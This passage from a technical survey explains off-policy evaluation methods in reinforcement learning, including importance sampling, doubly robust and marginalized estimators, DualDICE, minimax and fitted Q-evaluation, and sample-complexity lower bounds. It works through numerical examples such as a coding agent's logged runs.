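Suppose that in the 60/40 example, 60% of runs succeed on a 200-step task. Suppose also that the variance of 0.24 comes entirely from chance in the environment, whatever the agent does, and that each step contributes an equal share on average. With perfect predictions, the doubly robust estimate has a variance of about 80 per run, compared with 1,530 for whole-run weighting. With 10,000 logged runs, this reduces the standard error from 0.39 to 0.09, but only about 30 fresh runs of the new agent would also give 0.09. The variance of the doubly robust estimate also still grows by about 4% with each added step.

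Imperfect predictions add to this. If the model's predictions are 5 percentage points too high for edits and 5 points too low for test runs at every step, the second term adds another 159 over 200 steps. This contribution keeps growing unless the errors shrink exponentially during the run.

The method works best when the environment has little randomness and the model is good. Jiang and Li tested it on Mountain Car, a simulated driving task with 100 steps and no randomness after the start. With a suitable split of 5,000 logged runs, it beat both per-decision weighting and its weighted version for all four target policies. In Sailing, a task with random transitions, weighted importance sampling did as well as the method for two of the four policies. On the taxi task, Bossens and Thomas found that a weighted doubly robust estimator had a larger error than weighted importance sampling at every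 length, and nearly 90 times as large at an effective length of 10 steps. A poor model is the most likely cause, since the same estimator had only a tenth of the error on the largest version of the line-walking task with random moves.

Relying more on the model can reduce the variance further. Thomas and Brunskill's MAGIC estimator mixes doubly robust estimates with purely model-based ones, choosing the mixture with the smallest estimated mean squared error. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likens this to using corrections for part of a run and the model alone for the rest. In Thomas and Brunskill's simulations, MAGIC often reduced the error by orders of magnitude. But a year after publishing these results, they and Guo wrote that on long tasks such estimators either still have high variance or depend entirely on the model, which may be badly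 biased.

*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially when the evaluator cannot observe the full Markov state. Jiang and Li proved that when the state is the whole history, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than their estimator has when its predictions are perfect, unless the evaluator knows more about the environment.

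## Weighting states instead of whole trajectories

The limit Jiang and Li proved applies when the state is the whole history. If different routes can lead to the same state, as in the robot's maze, an evaluator can use marginalized importance sampling. This method replaces the long product of ratios with a comparison of how often the two agents are in each state at each step.

### Pooling the routes to a state

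Let d_t^π(s, a) be the probability that the new agent is in state s at step t and takes action a there, and let d_t^μ(s, a) be the same probability for the old agent. Liu and colleagues prove that

E_μ(W_t | s, a) = d_t^π(s, a) / d_t^μ(s, a)

The left side is the average of W_t, the product of the first t ratios, over the old agent's runs that are in state s at step t and take action a. The new agent's probability of following any single route to that point is W_t times the old agent's. Multiplying the old agent's probability of each route by W_t and summing over all routes therefore gives d_t^π(s, a), and dividing by d_t^μ(s, a) turns this sum into the average.

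Suppose the old agent has a 0.10 probability of reaching a certain square by a common route and turning left there, and a 0.02 probability of doing so by a rare route. The weights are 0.5 for the common route and 4 for the rare one. The new agent therefore reaches the square and turns left with probability 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.13, compared with 0.12 for the old agent. Every logged run that turns left there gets a weight of 0.13/0.12 ≈ 1.08, instead of 0.5 or 4 depending on its route.

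This keeps the estimate unbiased only if the reward for a given state and action does not depend on the route taken to that state, which is always true in a Markov decision process. If runs that reached this square by the rare route also earned more there, equal weights would undercount that reward.

In the 60/40 example, suppose that what happens at each step depends only on the current action and the one before it. The previous action can then serve as the state, and the weight at each step is the product of two ratios, one for each action. This weight is 1.44 after two edits, 0.96 after one edit and one test run, and 0.64 after two test runs. Its mean square is 1.04², or 1.0816, at every step after the first. The mean square of W_t, by contrast, reaches 2,551 at step 200.

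Pooling can increase variance on very short tasks. In the last of the two-step examples, the state at step 2 is the same whichever action came first, so pooling drops the first ratio from the weight on the second reward. This lowers the variance of the second term from 0.1728 to 0.16. But it also removes a covariance of −0.032, which counts twice in the total variance, so the total rises from 0.2688 to 0.32. Liu and colleagues prove that pooling has no more variance than per-decision weighting if it does not raise the covariance between any two steps. They expect this condition to hold more often on long tasks, where distant steps are only weakly related.

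### Moving the state distribution forward

The evaluator does not know the new agent's state distribution, because it depends on how the environment responds. Xie and colleagues estimate it from the logs, one step at a time:

1. Both agents face the same starting states, so the share of logged runs that start in each state serves for both.
2. For each state s, take the logged runs that are in s at step t and weight each one by u_t, the ratio for its action at that step alone. The weighted share that moves on to state s′ estimates the new agent's probability of going from s to s′.
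3. Multiply the new agent's estimated share of runs in each state by these probabilities and add up the results. This gives its state distribution at step t + 1.
4. Average u_t·r_t over the logged runs in each state to estimate the new agent's reward there. Multiply by the new agent's estimated share of runs in that state, and sum over all states and steps.

For example, suppose a bug is present or fixed. An edit fixes a present bug 30% of the time and brings back a fixed one 10% of the time, while running the tests changes nothing. All 4,000 logged runs start with the bug present. At step 1, 2,000 of them make an edit, and 600 of those edits fix the bug. Each of those 600 runs gets a weight of 1.2, so the new agent's estimated chance of fixing the bug at step 1 is 600 × 1.2/4,000 = 0.18.

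At step 2, 510 of the 3,400 runs with the bug present fix it, and 30 of the 600 runs with the bug already fixed bring it back. The new agent's estimated probability of fixing the bug is 510 × 1.2/3,400 = 0.18, and its estimated probability of bringing it back is 30 × 1.2/600 = 0.06. By step 3, the new agent's estimated share of runs with the bug fixed is 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.18 × 0.94 = 0.317, compared with 0.27 for the old agent.

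The ratio between the two agents' shares of runs with the bug fixed is 1.2 at step 2, 1.17 at step 3 and about 1.01 at step 20. It returns to 1 because both shares eventually settle at 75%. For runs with the bug present, the ratio never falls below 0.88. By contrast, the product of 20 action ratios can range from 0.01 to 38.

### An error that grows as H³

With enough logs, Xie and colleagues show, the mean squared error is approximately

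(1/n) · Σ E_μ[(d_t^π(s_t)/d_t^μ(s_t))² · Var_μ(u_t·(r_t + V(s_(t+1))) | s_t)]

plus Var(V(s_1))/n for the draw of the starting state. The sum runs over all steps, and V(s) is the reward that the new agent can still expect from state s. One squared ratio of state probabilities takes the place of the squares of all the earlier action ratios in the doubly robust estimator's variance.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V can be as large as H. Each step can then add an amount of order H², and H steps can add H³. Xie and colleagues' Corollary 1 gives the constants:

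mean squared error ≤ (4/n) · U · U_s · (Hσ² + H³)

As before, U is the largest action ratio. U_s is the largest ratio of state probabilities at any step, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of a single reward. On a pass-or-fail task, V never exceeds 1, so the error grows only linearly with H.

The corollary applies to an estimate clipped to the possible range of returns, and the number of runs, n, must meet two conditions. First, n must exceed 16·ln(n) divided by the old agent's smallest state probability at any step. Second, n must exceed 4H·U·U_s divided by the smallest value, across all states and steps, of the larger of the two agents' state probabilities. If neither U nor U_s exceeds 1.2, about 46,000 runs are enough for an 80-step task when the rarest state has a probability of 1% under both agents, and about 4,600 when it has a probability of 10%.

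Xie and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated share of runs in a state grows at most linearly with the step number, even though each estimated distribution builds on the one before. They point out that a naive calculation would have small errors grow exponentially. An early error puts some probability in the wrong states, but later steps only move that probability around.

### Counting each action separately

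Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, removed one factor of H by changing how the evaluator estimates transitions and rewards. For each state and action, they calculate the share of logged runs that moved to each next state. They then average these shares over the actions, weighting each action by the new agent's known probability of taking it. They estimate rewards the same way.

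Suppose that 2,060 of the 4,000 logged runs in the bug example happen to edit at step 1, and 618 of those edits fix the bug. Xie and colleagues' method estimates the new agent's chance of fixing it as 618 × 1.2/4,000 = 0.185. Yin and Wang's method gives 0.6 × 618/2,060 = 0.18, because dividing by the actual number of edits cancels out their random surplus.

Yin and Wang's estimator does not use the old agent's probabilities at all, so it works on logs that never recorded them. It is equivalent to building a model of the environment from counts and computing the new agent's value in that model. But it needs a finite set of actions and repeated visits to every pair of state and action that the new agent uses. For large n its mean squared error is

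(1/n) · Σ E_μ[(d_t^π(s_t, a_t)/d_t^μ(s_t, a_t))² · Var(r_t + V(s_(t+1)) | s_t, a_t)]

plus the same starting-state term. The variance inside is now for a given action, so only chance in the environment contributes to it.

This expression equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can achieve with a given model and amount of data. The bound depends on how much the probabilities of the possible logs change with the unknown quantities, here the transition probabilities and rewards. If changing one of these quantities barely affects the log probabilities, no estimator can determine it precisely. Yin and Wang note that in large samples the bound also limits biased estimators, since none can do better in every environment close to the true one.

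Jiang and Li derived the bound for processes in which different routes can lead to the same state. They stress that it depends on the evaluator's assumptions. Assuming more structure lowers the bound, but every assumption makes the estimate less credible. The bound for recurring states is lower than the bound for whole histories because the evaluator assumes that the state contains everything relevant about the past.

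### Why one factor of H disappears

The Cramér–Rao bound is a sum of H terms, each of which can be of order H², so it also looks like H³. But the terms cannot all be large at once. Yin and Wang show this by splitting the variance that each step adds to a fresh run's return into a part from the environment and a part from the agent's choice. For a fixed starting state,

Var_π(G) = Σ E_π[Var(r_t + V(s_(t+1)) | s_t, a_t)] + Σ E_π[Var(Q(s_t, a_t) | s_t)]

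where Q(s, a) is the reward the new agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The variance of G is at most H²/4, so the first sum on the right cannot exceed that either. The Cramér–Rao bound contains the same variances, but it averages them over the old agent's runs and multiplies them by squared ratios. Switching to the new agent's runs uses up one of the two ratios, and the other is at most U·U_s. The bound is therefore at most U·U_s·H²/(4n).

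For a success rate, the same argument gives a limit of U·U_s/(4n), which is the limit for fresh runs multiplied by the constant U·U_s. This limit does not grow with H unless the ratios do.

The error of Xie and colleagues' method also includes the variance of u_t·Q(s_t, a_t) over the old agent's choices, which this argument does not limit. In their example, a task gives a reward of 1/2 at every step of its second half, whatever the agent does. The total reward is certain, so the Cramér–Rao bound is zero. But Q is at least H/4 throughout the first half and is multiplied by the random action ratios, so the method's error still grows as H³.

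The 60/40 example shows the difference on a pass-or-fail task. As before, 60% of runs succeed and all the variance comes from chance in the environment, in equal shares per step. Suppose the state records the last action and a few levels of progress. The table gives the variance per logged run, which would be 0.24 for a fresh run:

| Decisions (H) | Whole-run weights | Doubly robust with perfect predictions | Xie and colleagues | Yin and Wang |
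|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 1,530 | 80 | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 197 million | 4.1 million | 10.2 | 0.26 |

At 200 steps, 10,000 logs are worth about 9,200 fresh runs with Yin and Wang's estimator, 565 with Xie and colleagues', and fewer than two with whole-run weights.

Counting by action can even be more precise than averaging an agent's own runs. Suppose an agent runs the tests 60% of the time and succeeds if and only if it runs them. Averaging 100 runs estimates its success rate with a standard error of 0.049. An evaluator who already knows the 60% figure can calculate the success rate exactly after seeing the result of each action once.

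These results concern the average squared error. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Yin and Wang split the logs into batches and average the batches' estimates. If the old agent visits all pairs of states and actions about equally often, this bound on the error is of order H√(SA/n), ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A bound that holds for all deterministic policies at once, which an evaluator might need to choose the best of many candidates, is larger by a factor of √(HS), or about 28 with 80 steps and 10 states.

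If the set of actions is very large or infinite, the same action rarely appears twice in the same state, so Yin and Wang's counts are useless. Xie and colleagues conjectured that H³ is unavoidable in this case. In their January 2025 review, Yin and colleagues still called this an open problem.

### One ratio for all steps

Some tasks have no natural end, such as keeping a server running. For these, *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou, 2018) uses a single ratio for each state, w(s), at every step. This ratio is the long-run share of time the new agent spends in state s, divided by the old agent's share.

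Xie and colleagues restate the method for a finite number of states. A stationary distribution does not change from one step to the next, so w(s′) must equal the average of u_t·w(s_t) over the logged transitions that arrive in s′. This gives one equation per state, and the evaluator can solve them together for the ratios w, scaled to average 1 over the logs. Every step of every run contributes to the same equations, so a single long run can be enough.

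The method assumes that the process settles into a long-run pattern. In the bug example, both agents have the bug fixed 75% of the time in the long run, so w is 1 for both states. These weights are right for a very long run, but at step 3 the correct ratio for runs with the bug fixed is 1.17. On a short task, the estimate would not reflect that the new agent fixes the bug sooner, and more logs would not correct the error.

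### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated tasks, repeating each test 128 times. In a two-state task designed to be hard, an agent starts in a state without rewards and picks a number between 0 and 1 at each step. It moves to the other state only if the number falls within a band of width 1/H, whose position changes from step to step. It then stays there, earning 1 per step during the second half of the run. The old agent picks numbers uniformly, while the new one picks 95% of the time from the lower half of the range, which contains the band.

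With H at 64, the error of marginalized importance sampling fell in proportion to 1/√n from the smallest samples on. The importance-sampling baselines, which rely on whole-run products, did not reach that rate even with 4,096 runs. They used per-decision weights, with and without dividing by the total weight. The stationary method stopped improving as logs accumulated, because it in effect assumes that every agent is in the rewarding state from the start, while agents end up there only in the long run.

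Xie and colleagues then fixed n at 1,024 and varied H. The relative error grew like √H. Since the true value grows in proportion to H, the mean squared error grew like H³, as in the corollary's worst case. The product-based estimators were more accurate on short tasks but deteriorated quickly as H increased.

Yin and Wang ran a similar task with two actions, only one of which can lead to the rewarding state at each step. The old agent chose each action half the time, while the new one chose them 25% and 75% of the time. With 1,024 runs, the relative error of Xie and colleagues' estimator again grew like √H, doubling whenever the task became four times as long, while the error of Yin and Wang's levelled off.

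Xie and colleagues also tested the methods on Mountain Car, with 100 steps, rounding position and velocity to get a finite set of states. Marginalized importance sampling performed well there too, but the stationary method gave wrong values because in the long run the car is always at the finish. Adding a doubly robust correction made the estimates less accurate. They suggest this was because the correction left only half the logs for estimating the state distribution.

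### Polynomial growth is still growth

Even with exact ratios of state probabilities, an estimate can have a variance of H². In an example by Liu and colleagues, the first action leads into one of two corridors. Every step in one corridor gives a reward of 1, and steps in the other give none. The old agent picks a corridor at random and the new one always picks the rewarded one, so the weights are 2 in the rewarded corridor and 0 in the other. Each logged run gives an estimate of either 2H or 0, while the true value is H, so the variance is H².

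Yin and Wang's estimator would get this example exactly right once one logged run went down the paying corridor. But if the environment picks the corridor at random, with even odds, fresh runs have a variance of H²/4, and no reweighting of the logs can avoid it. In both versions, the standard error stays a fixed fraction of H as H grows.

### Which states will do

The state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. If it leaves something out, the estimate has a bias that more logs do not remove. For example, treating Jajoo's two identical-looking corridors as one state mixes runs with different chances of a reward.

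For weighting states to help, runs with different weights must also reach the same state. Suppose the state in the 60/40 example is the number of edits so far. That number determines the weight completely, so pooling runs with the same number changes nothing, and the mean square of the ratio is again 2,551, even though the state has only 201 possible values after 200 decisions. The H² and H³ bounds still hold, but U_s is now 1.2^200, so they no longer give polynomial growth.

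Sometimes the evaluator sees the full state only at certain steps. Xie and colleagues then take the ratio for the last observed state and multiply it by the action ratios since then. If the 60/40 agent's state is visible every ten steps, the mean square of the weight never exceeds 1.04^11, or 1.54. The exponent depends on the longest gap between observed states instead of on H. On a task whose state is visible at every other step, their estimator was more accurate than importance sampling on long runs. A model that treated all the unseen states as one state failed.

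The logs now need to cover the states the new agent reaches at each step, rather than whole runs like its own, because the method can combine the first half of one run with the second half of another that passed through the same state at the same step. But if the new agent reaches a state at step 40 that no logged run visited at step 40, the calculation has no transitions to continue from. It then omits that share of the new agent's runs, along with all their later rewards.

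Long before that point, having many states makes the estimates noisy. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a repository define about a million states, most of which would not appear in 10,000 logs. If no two runs share a state after the start, each estimated transition comes from a single run, and computing the state distribution step by step multiplies that run's ratios together. Xie and colleagues' estimator then gives exactly the same result as per-decision importance sampling, so its variance is also exponential.

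## Learning state weights when there are too many states to count

Counting works only if the same states keep turning up in the logs. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every state in its logs appears only once. An evaluator can still estimate the ratio of state probabilities by fitting a function to it, such as a neural network that takes a description of the state and action and returns a weight. Data from one state then helps estimate the weights of similar states, even if none of them recurs. But the estimate depends on how well the function fits, and on long tasks a small misfit can bring back exponential growth.

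Most of these methods use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps. They give step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), and these weights add up to 1. Averaging over the steps with these weights gives a single distribution over states and actions, d^π(s, a). The value becomes a weighted average of the reward per step, and H is replaced by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

### A balance condition for the weights

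Under the new agent, the probability of a state must equal the probability flowing into it, from runs that start there and from runs that arrive from elsewhere:

d^π(s′) = (1 − γ)·p(s′) + γ·Σ d^π(s)·π(a|s)·T(s′|s, a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. In the bug example, the new agent fixes a present bug with probability 0.18 per step and reintroduces a fixed one with probability 0.06. With γ = 0.9, let x be the new agent's discounted share of steps with the bug fixed. Every run starts with the bug present, so x = 0.9 × [0.18(1 − x) + 0.94x], which gives x = 0.513. The same calculation for the old agent gives 0.482. The ratio of the new agent's share to the old agent's is therefore 1.063 when the bug is fixed and 0.941 when it is present. Multiplying this ratio by 1.2 for an edit or 0.8 for a test run gives the weight w(s, a) for each state and action.

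With too many states to list, nobody can solve these equations one by one. But the evaluator can check them on average. Take any function f of the state and action, and write f(s, π) for its average over the new agent's choice of action in s. The correct weights satisfy

E_μ[w(s, a)·(f(s, a) − γf(s′, π))] = (1 − γ)·E[f(s_1, π)]

for every f. If f is 1 when the bug is fixed and 0 otherwise, this is the balance condition for that one state. The left side is an average over logged steps, and the right side needs only starting states and the new policy. Neither side contains the old agent's action probabilities, which the 2018 method with a single ratio per state did require.

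### Testing candidate weights

*Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2019) builds an estimator from this condition. The evaluator chooses a class of candidate weight functions and a class F of test functions (also called critics). For each candidate, the evaluator finds the test function that produces the largest gap between the two sides of the equation. The method, minimax weight learning, picks the candidate whose largest gap is smallest. The estimated value is then the average of w(s, a)·r over the logged steps.

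Suppose the reward in the bug example is 1 for every step with the bug fixed, so the new agent's value is 0.513. We first try giving every logged step a weight of 1. Testing these weights with a function that is 1 for edits gives 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.04 on the left and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 on the right, so they fail. Weights of 1.2 for edits and 0.8 for test runs pass that test, but they don't account for how edits change later states. They give an estimated value of 0.482, the same as the old agent's.

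Testing the second candidate with the function for "bug fixed" gives a gap of only 0.00964. The estimate is off by about three times that, because having the bug fixed is worth 3.16 more in future rewards than having it present (0.00964 × 3.16 = 0.0305). In general, the error of the estimate equals the gap when the test function is the new agent's true Q. If F contains Q, or functions whose weighted average is Q, the error cannot exceed the largest gap over F.

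The weights can be wrong. If F contained only Q, a constant weight of 1.063 on every step would pass and give the right value. But the evaluator does not know Q, so F has to be large enough to include it. A larger F needs more data, because with enough tests some will show large gaps by chance.

Finding the worst test function can itself be a hard optimisation problem. For some classes of test functions defined by a kernel (a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are), the largest gap has an explicit formula, which leaves only the search for w.

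### DualDICE

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, reached the same weights by a different route. It starts from the fact that ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. If m is the probability of a state and action in the logs and n is their probability under the new agent, the minimum is at the desired ratio. Doing this for all states and actions at once means minimising

½·E_μ[x(s, a)²] − E_π[x(s, a)]

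The second average is over the new agent's runs, which the evaluator does not have. Nachum and colleagues therefore substitute x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], where a′ is the new agent's action in s′. Over the new agent's discounted steps, the term subtracted at each step cancels the term added at the next. This leaves (1 − γ)·E[ν(s_1, a_1)], which depends only on the first step.

One difficulty remains. The first term now contains the square of an average over possible next states, while each logged step has only one next state. If ν(s′) is 0 or 2 with equal odds, the square of the average is 1 but the average of the squares is 2. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem, because a second, independent draw of the next state would solve it. DualDICE instead replaces ½x² with the maximum over ζ of xζ − ½ζ², which contains no square of an average. The objective becomes

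E_μ[(ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′))·ζ(s, a) − ½ζ(s, a)²] − (1 − γ)·E[ν(s_1, a_1)]

which the evaluator minimises over ν and maximises over ζ, typically with two neural networks trained against each other. At the solution, ζ(s, a) is the weight, and the average of ζ(s, a)·r is the estimated value.

Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error by the sum of three terms: one for how well the networks can represent the solution, one for how far training stops short of it, and one that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of logged steps. More flexible networks reduce the first term but make the second hard to control or even estimate.

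### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation learns the value function directly and uses no weights. For a task of H steps, the evaluator first fits a function Q̂_H that predicts the last reward from the last state and action. The evaluator then fits Q̂_{H−1} to the logged reward at step H−1 plus Q̂_H(s_H, π), which is the prediction for the next state averaged over the new agent's choice of action. The evaluator repeats this back to step 1, then averages Q̂_1 over starting states and the new agent's first actions to estimate the new agent's value.

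For the coding agent, the first regression would predict whether the hidden tests pass, given the final repository and action. The next would use those predictions in place of outcomes, so errors in each regression carry over to the next. In the discounted version, a single function covers all steps, and the evaluator repeats the regression until the function stops changing, which may never happen.

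Uehara and colleagues also exchanged the roles in their own method. Minimax Q-function learning searches for a function q and uses weights g as the tests, looking for a q that makes

E_μ[g(s, a)·(r + γq(s′, π) − q(s, a))]

close to zero for every g. The error in the value equals this expression when g is the true weight function.

### Combining the two so that errors multiply

Weights and value functions can also correct each other. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the doubly robust sum and replace each product of action ratios with a ratio of state and action probabilities:

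V̂(s_1) + Σ ŵ_t(s_t, a_t)·(r_t + V̂(s_(t+1)) − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

Here ŵ_t estimates the ratio at step t. The evaluator splits the logs into parts and, for each part, uses functions fitted on the other parts.

If either the weights or the value function is exact, the estimate is right on average. If both are wrong, the bias comes from the product of their errors. In the discounted bug example, the second candidate's weights alone miss the value by 0.031, and a value function that is 10% too low everywhere would alone miss it by 0.051. Combining them gives 0.510, an error of 0.003.

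Because the two functions' errors are multiplied together, neither function has to be very accurate. With 10,000 logs, the sampling error is of order 1/√n, or 0.01. Two functions with errors of order 0.1 produce a bias of about the same size. If both errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), the bias becomes negligible relative to the sampling error in large samples. The variance then reaches the lowest possible level. Yin and Wang reached the same expression by counting, but they needed a finite set of states. Knowing the old agent's action probabilities does not lower that level.

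### Coverage, realizability and completeness

The guarantees for these methods combine three assumptions.

Coverage, in symbols, means that d^π(s, a) ≤ C·d^μ(s, a) for some constant C and every s and a.

Realizability means that the class of functions the evaluator searches contains the right one. For a value function, this is written Q ∈ F. Ordinary regression makes the same assumption.

A class F is complete if 𝒯f ∈ F for every f ∈ F, where (𝒯f)(s, a) is the average of r + γf(s′, π) given s and a, which is what one backward step computes from f. The true Q does not change under a backward step, so a class containing only Q is complete. Adding one wrong function f usually breaks completeness, because the class must then also contain 𝒯f, 𝒯𝒯f and so on. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, points out that enlarging the class can make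 completeness fail by more. In ordinary statistics, by contrast, an analyst who suspects that a model is too simple can enlarge it.

| Method | What it learns | What the classes must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax weight learning | weights w | w, with Q among the tests |
| Minimax Q-function learning | value function Q | Q, with w among the tests |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | value function Q | Q, and the result of a backward step from any member |

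A two-state example, of a kind known since the 1990s, shows why fitted Q-evaluation needs completeness. Both states lead to the second one, rewards average zero, and half of the logged steps start in each state. The class contains every function that assigns some number θ to the first state and 2θ to the second. The true values are zero, so the class is realizable with θ = 0. If noise makes the regression for the final step return θ = 0.001, the target one step earlier is 0.002 for both states. No function in the class fits that target, and the least-squares fit is θ = 0.0012. Each step backward multiplies the error in θ by 1.2, so after 40 steps it is about 1.5.

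The error would not grow if the class had a separate number for each state, which would make it complete. Nor would it grow if the regression used only the second state, where the new agent spends all its time after the first step. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) trace the instability to a mismatch in how errors are measured. The regression keeps errors small on average over the logged states, but the backward step is stable only if errors are measured over the states the new agent visits.

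### The exponential returns

A better algorithm could solve the two-state example, but Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that for some problems no algorithm can help. They describe each state and action by a vector φ(s, a) of d features, with length at most 1, and assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in these features at each step. This is a stronger form of realizability than the methods above require.

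They also assume that the logs cover the features as evenly as possible. The smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ] measures how much data the logs contain in the direction they cover least, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1/d at every step, the maximum. For a single decision, ordinary least squares would then need only a polynomial number of samples. For H decisions, Theorem 4.1 says that any algorithm needs

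Ω((d/2)^H)

samples to estimate the value within a constant error with probability 0.9. The symbol Ω means "at least this many, up to a constant factor".

The construction has d/2 ordinary states at each step, plus one special state that never appears in the logs. One action leads from any state to the next step's special state. The other leads from an ordinary state to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. Each ordinary state has its own feature for the first action, and the special state's feature vector is the sum of those d/2 features divided by √(d/2). Because values are linear in the features, the special state must be worth √(d/2) times as much as taking the first action in an ordinary state. That action is worth the same as the special state one step later, so going back one step multiplies the value by √(d/2).

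The only information in the logs about these values is in the ordinary states' rewards at the last step, which are +1 or −1 and average either zero or (d/2)^(−H/2). A run that starts in the special state has a value of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With 8 features and 20 steps, the evaluator has to distinguish an average reward of zero from one of about one millionth, which takes on the order of 4^20 samples, or a trillion.

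Backward regression on this example starts with an error of about 1/√N, where N is the number of samples per step, and multiplies it by √(d/2) at every step, where d is the number of features. With 8 features, the error doubles at every step. With a million samples per step, the error is 0.001 at the end of the task and about 1,000 at the beginning, although the value being estimated can only be 0 or 1.

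The special states are missing from the logs, so coverage in the sense of d^π ≤ C·d^μ fails completely, and perhaps no method should be expected to work. An evaluator who trusts a linear model would still normally consider the logs sufficient, because they cover every feature. The same mistake is possible with a neural network's learned features, since a new state may look like a mixture of familiar ones.

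Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021) studied the discounted version in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. When dγ² exceeds 1, where d is the number of features and γ is the discount factor, they construct problems that need a number of samples exponential in d. This holds even with the best possible feature coverage, where the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d. If that eigenvalue drops to γ²/d, a decrease of about 2% at γ = 0.99, no amount of data is enough to solve some problems.

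### A barrier at three steps

Evaluation can still require many samples when the data cover the states themselves. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that no state and action is more than 16 times as likely under any policy as in the data, and that the evaluator knows every policy's value function is one of two candidates. They prove that any algorithm still needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) samples to find a policy close to the best, where S is the number of states, and note that the construction extends to evaluating a policy.

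This barrier comes from the number of states, not from errors accumulating over a long run, since it already exists for three-step tasks. Sixty yes-or-no facts define 2^60 states, whose cube root is about a million.

The data in this construction include states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones, and when there are very many states, the samples are too sparse to tell the two kinds apart. Real logs contain only states that an agent reached, so Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data that a mixture of policies could have produced. For such data, the number of samples must be at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where C is the coverage constant.

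### What restores polynomial growth

One remedy is to keep the new agent close to the logs at every step. Wang and colleagues bound the squared error of backward regression by a constant times

C_1·C_2 ⋯ C_H · dH⁵ · √(d·log(dH/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number C_h compares the features the new agent would meet at step h, after one step from the logged states, with those in the logs for that step. If every C_h is 1.1, their product over 80 steps is about 2,000. Since the bound falls only as 1/√N, cancelling that factor takes about four million times as much data. If every C_h is at most 1 + 1/H, the product stays below e, much as importance weights stay bounded when the two policies grow more alike on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues note that C_h can be as large as order d, in which case the bound is still exponential in H.

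Completeness also works, since backward regression with a complete linear class and good feature coverage needs a number of samples polynomial in H and d. Completeness rarely holds exactly, and the usual analysis adds a fixed error for the worst violation anywhere in the class, which more data can't remove. Zanette replaces this fixed error with a factor that multiplies the sampling error. Zanette argues that violations matter only for functions close to satisfying the backward equation, and that when the class contains the true Q, these violations shrink to zero as the solution improves. The factor depends on how fast they shrink and can range from harmless to exponential.

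The minimax methods don't require completeness, but they require two functions to be realizable instead of one. If the class of value functions contains Q, the class of tests contains w, and no weight in the class of tests exceeds C, the sampling error of minimax Q-function learning is of order C/((1 − γ)√n), apart from a term for the size of the classes. If C stays the same, doubling the effective length of the task then takes about four times as much data for the same error. The lower bounds don't contradict this, because the true weights are infinite in the linear construction of Wang and colleagues, and Foster and colleagues don't give the evaluator a class that contains the weights.

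van der Laan and Kallus reduced the requirement on the model to a single realizable function, the weight itself. Their method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), starts with every weight equal to 1 and repeats a forward step. It moves the weighted logged steps ahead by one transition under the new policy, mixes in a share 1 − γ of starting states, and fits new weights to the result.

The mixing makes this stable. Moving two distributions through the same transition cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting states multiplies it by at most γ. FORE also measures the quality of each fit by KL divergence, so fitting does not undo the progress, though it can in fitted Q-evaluation. At γ = 0.99, with unlimited data, 459 repetitions reduce the divergence from the true weights to at most 1% of its initial value.

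With finite data, the value error from sampling grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). But this guarantee requires that the new agent have some chance of visiting every state and action in the logs, and that the logarithm of any candidate weight differ from its average by at most some number R. The constants in the bound can grow like a power of e^(2R). If the largest weights grow exponentially with the length of the task, R grows linearly, so the constants can still grow exponentially.

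When coverage fails, a variant of FORE stops counting at the new agent's first step outside the covered region. If rewards are never negative, the quantity it estimates is a lower bound on the new agent's value. The share of the new agent's discounted steps that comes before this cutoff measures how much of its behaviour the logs cover.

### How the estimators compare in tests

Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an earlier method that learns state weights from action ratios. The two were about equally accurate on the simulated taxi task, which has few enough states to solve the equations exactly. They used neural networks for Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Reacher, where it steers a jointed arm. DualDICE came close to the true values on both tasks. The earlier method came close on Cartpole only when the old and new agents were similar, and its training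 on Reacher was too unstable to learn anything.

Uehara and colleagues ran their own comparison on CartPole, which included DualDICE, and minimax Q-function learning had the lowest error. They caution that the methods are hard to compare directly because they need different function classes. In both comparisons, the winning method's developers set up the test. The 2019 *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* compared many estimators across varied simulated tasks and found that none was best on every task.

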